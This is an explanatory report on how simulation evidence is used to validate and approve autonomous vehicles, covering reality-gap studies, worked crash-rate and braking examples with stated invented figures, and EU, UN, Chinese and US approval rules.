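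*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives an example from a slow test vehicle that needed only 18 centimetres to brake. The fully simulated vehicle stopped 12% too soon and turned left too tightly, with a radius 0.81 metres (45%) too small. Its error on right turns was only 0.16 metres, probably because engineers had calibrated it on right turns. A new policy that turned left more often would have made the simulator less accurate overall, consistent with the Mobileye argument. However, engineers can find this fault by checking the steering, without an accident. Putting the physical vehicle into the test removed both steering errors.

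**Models of other drivers.** The odd manoeuvre in the Mobileye argument exploits simulated human reactions, the part of a simulator that is hardest to check in this way. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares two descriptions of the random variation in how people and automated vehicles drive. Simulations based on a normal distribution consistently produced too few crashes. Simulations based on a distribution that makes large deviations more common produced crash rates consistent with real ones, for both human-driven and automated vehicles.

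Another approach is to adjust the simulated drivers until their crashes resemble real ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adds human errors to simulated traffic and changes the frequency of each until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. The method assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes. After this adjustment, agreement with the same statistics is no longer independent evidence that the simulator is right. Past crashes also cannot show how people would react to a manoeuvre that no car has yet made.

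**Physical tests of new behaviour.** The simulator runs the real driving software, so an odd manoeuvre can appear there even if the simulated drivers respond to it wrongly. Engineers can run the old and new versions through the same scenarios, look for actions that only the new one takes, and stage those on a track with human drivers. This helps only if the simulator contains the situation that triggers the manoeuvre. Even then, an action that occurs once in 100 million runs would take about 300 million random runs to find reliably.

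In the final step of Zhao and colleagues' method, the team repeats the REF check after release as road data accumulate, and withdraws its approval of the simulator if the check fails. How much this can reveal depends on how often the hazard causes accidents. If a new version's odd behaviour caused an accident once in 100,000 hours, a fleet driving 3 million miles a week at 30 mph would have about one such accident a week. If it caused one only once in 100 million hours, there would be less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing such an accident in all of Waymo's 271 million driverless miles.

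This remaining gap is a strong objection to using simulation to prove near-perfect safety, but a much weaker one to more modest claims. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatality per million hours of driving and argue that society will demand a rate a thousand times lower. If a hazard caused one accident per 100 million hours and every one were fatal, it alone would produce ten times their target rate but only 1% of the human rate, too little to affect a claim that the car is safer than human drivers.

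Their own solution, a set of formal rules for driving decisions, does not fully avoid the problem. It relies on the car's sensing subsystems being independent, and the experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that such independence is hard to establish.

### From road near misses to a crash rate

We can extend the example to a crash rate. Suppose a near miss is an event in which the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, and that the road and simulated scenarios both follow the operational distribution. The road tests give an estimate of the near-miss rate, the simulator makes that estimate more precise, and a tail model fitted to simulated near misses gives the chance that a near miss becomes a crash. The fitted scale is 0.4 seconds and the shape is −0.20, as in the earlier tail model example. All figures except those from Zhao and colleagues are invented, and the crash rate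 is far too high for a car on public roads.

| Link | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses, from 500 road scenarios | 3.4% of scenarios | 1.8% to 5.0% |
| Near misses, after pairing with the simulator | 3.4% of scenarios | 2.3% to 4.6% |
| Chance that a near miss becomes a crash, from 1,415 simulated near misses | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 350 |
| Crashes, from multiplying the last two estimates | 1 in 30,000 scenarios | 1 in 93,000 to 1 in 9,700 |

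The squared relative error of a product of two independent estimates is approximately the sum of their squared relative errors. Here the relative standard error is about 17% for the near-miss rate and 55% for the chance of a crash (measured on a logarithmic scale), so the combined error is √(0.17² + 0.55²) ≈ 0.58. To get the 95% range, divide and multiply the estimate by e^(1.96 × 0.58), or about 3.1.

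Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the tail. The paired scenarios halved the variance of the near-miss rate, but this hardly improved the crash estimate, lowering the factor only from about 3.3 to 3.1. The team would gain more from simulating more near misses, which would reduce the sampling error in the tail.

However, more simulation cannot correct a bias in the shape of the tail, and the range in the table does not account for it. The team has checked how often the simulator produces near misses but not how severe they are. The crash rate would be one in 7,200 scenarios, about four times the estimate, if the real shape were −0.15, and one in 1.9 million if it were −0.25. The 17 real near misses are too few to distinguish between these possibilities, because they determine the shape only to within about 0.4 either way. Measuring it to within 0.05 would take about 1,000 real near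 misses, or 29,000 road scenarios, which is still fewer than the 90,000 needed for even three crashes at the estimated rate.

The chain also relies on the tail model's assumption that near misses and crashes come from the same process. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt this for rare, difficult cases. Neither the paired estimate nor the fitted tail would include faults that cause crashes without near misses, such as a rare failure to detect a pedestrian. In this example, the only evidence against such faults is the absence of crashes in the 500 road scenarios, which limits the crash rate to 0.6%, about 180 times the estimate.

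The team can test the result with further driving. The estimate predicts about three crashes in the next 90,000 road scenarios, and the range in the table corresponds to an average of one to nine. Twenty crashes would show that some step in the estimate was wrong, and the recordings could show whether the simulator had produced the wrong severity for near misses or lacked the kinds of crash that occurred. For a car that crashes once in a million scenarios, a comparable test would take three million scenarios.

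## What approval rules require of simulation evidence

Before an authority accepts a simulated test result, it has to decide whether the simulator was suitable for that test, which regulators call *credibility*. A simulation toolchain (the programs and models that together produce the result) is credible if its user has documented that it is fit for a stated purpose. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) divides credibility into five properties: what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces real data (fidelity), how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and how well it suits the system and conditions being assessed.

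A simulator can be credible even when it shows that a car is unsafe, for example because the car brakes too late. Even if the car passes every simulated test, the simulator's credibility doesn't establish how often the car will fail on the road. Under the EU rules, the credibility assessment defines an "envelope" of permitted uses for the simulator, such as testing how a car brakes for pedestrians on dry streets at up to 40 km/h.

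### How the EU combines its evidence

The EU uses *type approval*, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The 2022 regulation covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points, or in car parks. It combines several kinds of evidence:

- **Audit.** The authority examines the manufacturer's safety management and its documented argument that the system is free of unreasonable risk.
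- **Track tests.** These include keeping in lane, following other vehicles and avoiding collisions. One test uses a pedestrian dummy that crosses at 5 km/h.
- **Road tests.** These cover junctions, roundabouts, national traffic rules and temporary changes such as roadworks.
- **Virtual tests.** Simulations can support the approval, but it "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests itself.
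- **In-service reporting.** The manufacturer must report serious collisions without delay and certain other problems within a month. It must also show every year that the vehicles' performance is consistent with the assessment made before release.

The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target position and other parameters for the tests, so the manufacturer cannot prepare for only one version of a test. Under the regulation, the yearly data should be given as rates per hour or kilometre, which would give European authorities the measure of exposure that American crash reports lack.

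The yearly reports provide limited evidence because they cover few vehicles. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the scheme used since 2022 allows at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year. The regulation amends the scheme by adding requirements for automated valet parking, so that the EU can lift the limit for that use first.

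Valet parking tests can also depend on the manufacturer's own description of the system. The car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path and cannot exceed 30 km/h. But in several tests the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", which the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If the system cannot detect a crouching toddler, a test with a larger dummy will not reveal the problem. The authority could insist on a smaller dummy, though, because it sets the pass and fail criteria and can require further scenarios.

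### What the manufacturer must show about its simulator

The manufacturer collects its evidence in a "simulation handbook". The main requirements are as follows:

| Subject | What the manufacturer must document |
|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | What the simulation is for, what it assumes, and why the accepted difference from reality is small enough for the test |
| Versions | What changed in each release, and which version and setup produced each result |
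| People | The competence of the teams that validate the simulator and use it |
| Data | The source and quality of the validation data, and whether they cover the functions being simulated |
| Programming and calculation | Checks for coding faults, unrealistic behaviour and numerical errors |
| Sensitivity | Which parameters affect the results most, and how engineers calibrated them |
| Comparison with reality | The scenarios, measures and thresholds used, and proof that the simulator meets them |
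| Uncertainty | How errors in the inputs, parameters and modelling assumptions affect the results |

How thoroughly a model must be assessed depends on how badly an error could hurt someone and how much the simulation influences the driving system. Some models need a full assessment, some need one only if the assessor decides so, and others are exempt.

The approval authority assesses the handbook and may choose to carry out physical tests of the complete toolchain. The manufacturer can reuse validation results from earlier assessments. This saves work when a simulator update changes only the menus, but it is risky when the update changes how the simulator draws pedestrians.

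The most demanding requirement is that the manufacturer must choose its validation scenarios so that the toolchain "will perform in the same manner" in scenarios not used for validation. No finite set of comparisons can guarantee this, and the regulation doesn't prescribe a method for showing it.

### One braking result in the approval file

The simulated car from the earlier example is travelling at 30 km/h when a child appears 12 metres ahead. It starts braking after 0.7 seconds and stops 1.2 metres short of the child. The test results and tolerances below are invented, but the steps follow the EU rules.

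1. **Identify the result.** The file names the simulator version and setup, and an identification number records the approved driving software. If the simulation contains random elements, engineers must be able to rerun it exactly.

2. **Check the purpose.** The handbook covers pedestrians on dry streets at up to 40 km/h, so the result is within scope. A run on ice would not be.

3. **Compare it with physical tests.** The manufacturer stages 20 similar stops on a track and compares when braking began and where the car stopped. It has decided to accept an average difference of half a metre in the stopping position, and must justify that choice, because the regulation gives no figure.

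4. **Add the uncertainty.** Suppose the braking delay is known to within 0.1 seconds and the deceleration of 7 m/s² to within 0.5. The first uncertainty changes the stopping position by about 0.83 metres and the second by about 0.36. If they are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(0.83² + 0.36²), or 0.9 metres. The car still stops short of the child. Had the child appeared 11.5 metres ahead, the simulated car would have stopped 0.7 metres short, too little to count as a pass with that safety margin.

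5. **Let the authority check.** The authority reviews the documents and chooses the settings for its own track test with a pedestrian dummy. The real car stops 0.9 metres short, which is consistent with the simulation.

6. **Monitor after release.** If the car later hits a child who then needs medical treatment, the manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay. They can request the supporting data and compare the collision with the approved tests.

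The file gives good evidence that the simulator can reproduce this kind of stop. It has no evidence on whether the simulator reproduces failures, because the car stopped in time in all 20 track tests and in their simulated versions. It also doesn't show how often children appear 12 metres ahead of the car.

### The United Nations rules

The UN forum voted in June 2026 on two related texts with different legal status. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 was adopted on 24 June, according to a law firm's summary, Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The regulation binds manufacturers only once countries put it into their own law, and Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its vehicle standards in the coming years.

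UN Regulation No. 185 is meant for countries that have agreed to recognise one another's vehicle approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls it a draft. Unless more than one-fifth of those countries object within six months, it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation (FIA), describes the regulation as already adopted. It was adopted by vote in June, but its legal adoption depends on the objection period.

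Both texts are built around the *safety case*, which according to Sidley is meant to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. For example, a manufacturer claiming that its car can avoid pedestrians on residential streets would support the claim with track results, simulations and an argument that the simulator is credible for this purpose. If an assessor rejects the argument about the simulator, no number of simulated results can support the claim.

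The global rules on simulation resemble the EU's. A June 2026 amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed guidance for Regulation No. 185 would also let assessors use simulation for their own confirmatory tests if the toolchain is suitable. Assessors could then try many more situations than a track allows, but those who use the manufacturer's simulator may miss the same failures as the manufacturer.

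Similar principles already apply to less automated cars. The UN rules for driver assistance, in which a human remains responsible, have their own annex on simulation credibility (text on EUR-Lex).

### China, the United States and Euro NCAP

China published its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, 肖 reports. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's delegate told a UN meeting that the national regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions. She was probably referring to this standard. A proposed change to China's traffic law would make the producer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the system is driving.

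The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can investigate and seek recalls afterwards. Oversight therefore depends heavily on the company's own safety case and on crash reports. Sifakis, who also objects to the lack of a coverage criterion, told Xiao that the American system has no clear rules for how a company proves safety. He expects China's approach to be an advantage in the long run, although it may slow development. Compulsory testing gives outsiders a common standard, but its value depends on whether the tests include the situations in which the car fails.

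Euro NCAP is a consumer programme that gives new cars safety ratings, so a manufacturer can sell a car without its approval. Like the paired tests described earlier, its virtual testing protocol compares simulated results with physical results for the same cases before using simulations of further cases. However, Euro NCAP first used this approach to assess occupant protection in side impacts. A simulation that correctly predicts the forces on a crash dummy may not reproduce the errors of a camera-based pedestrian detector.

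### Limits on risk and evidence of transfer

The EU regulation limits residual risk in principle by defining an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. UN News (2026) reports that the UN rules require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. These standards differ because the average human record includes drunk and distracted drivers.

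The EU regulation also gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of a target, but manufacturers can use other measures. At 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, less than half the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target through road driving alone, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death. At that speed, it would cover 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's driverless total.

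The yearly reports can confirm such a target only slowly. If all 1,500 vehicles permitted in a year each drove 3,000 hours and caused deaths at three times the target rate, there would still be about a 26% chance of no deaths that year.

The EU rules require a comparison between simulated and real results, but let the manufacturer choose the thresholds and the measures, such as detection rate, speed or the moment of braking. The credibility rules do not require a count of how many real failures also occur in simulation, so a simulator could satisfy them by matching the average stopping distance and still fail to reproduce most of the cases in which the detector overlooks a child.

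The European Commission argues that the framework has to leave these choices open because driving systems and simulators vary so much. For example, an error of half a metre may be acceptable for a motorway lane change but not for parking beside a wall. The UN drafts take the same approach more broadly. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

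This variety is a good reason not to set one tolerance in metres for every test, but a weaker reason not to ask for the number of shared and unshared failures, which a manufacturer could report for any simulator. Getting enough real failures is difficult, because the EU rules say that physical tests must avoid significant damage to the vehicle where other means of validation are available, and a good system will rarely fail on a track. Missed detections would be easier to collect than collisions, since engineers can record them without letting the car hit anything.

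Regulators acknowledge that the rules are unfinished. A UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones did not settle the levels of credibility, the treatment of uncertainty, the size of safety margins or the qualifications assessors need, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs also notes that a guidance document on simulation credibility adds no new obligations, and that the working party was still considering revisions to it in September 2026. It reports that the next phase of work is expected to include at least two rounds of amendments to the UN rules, with the final drafts due by January 2029.
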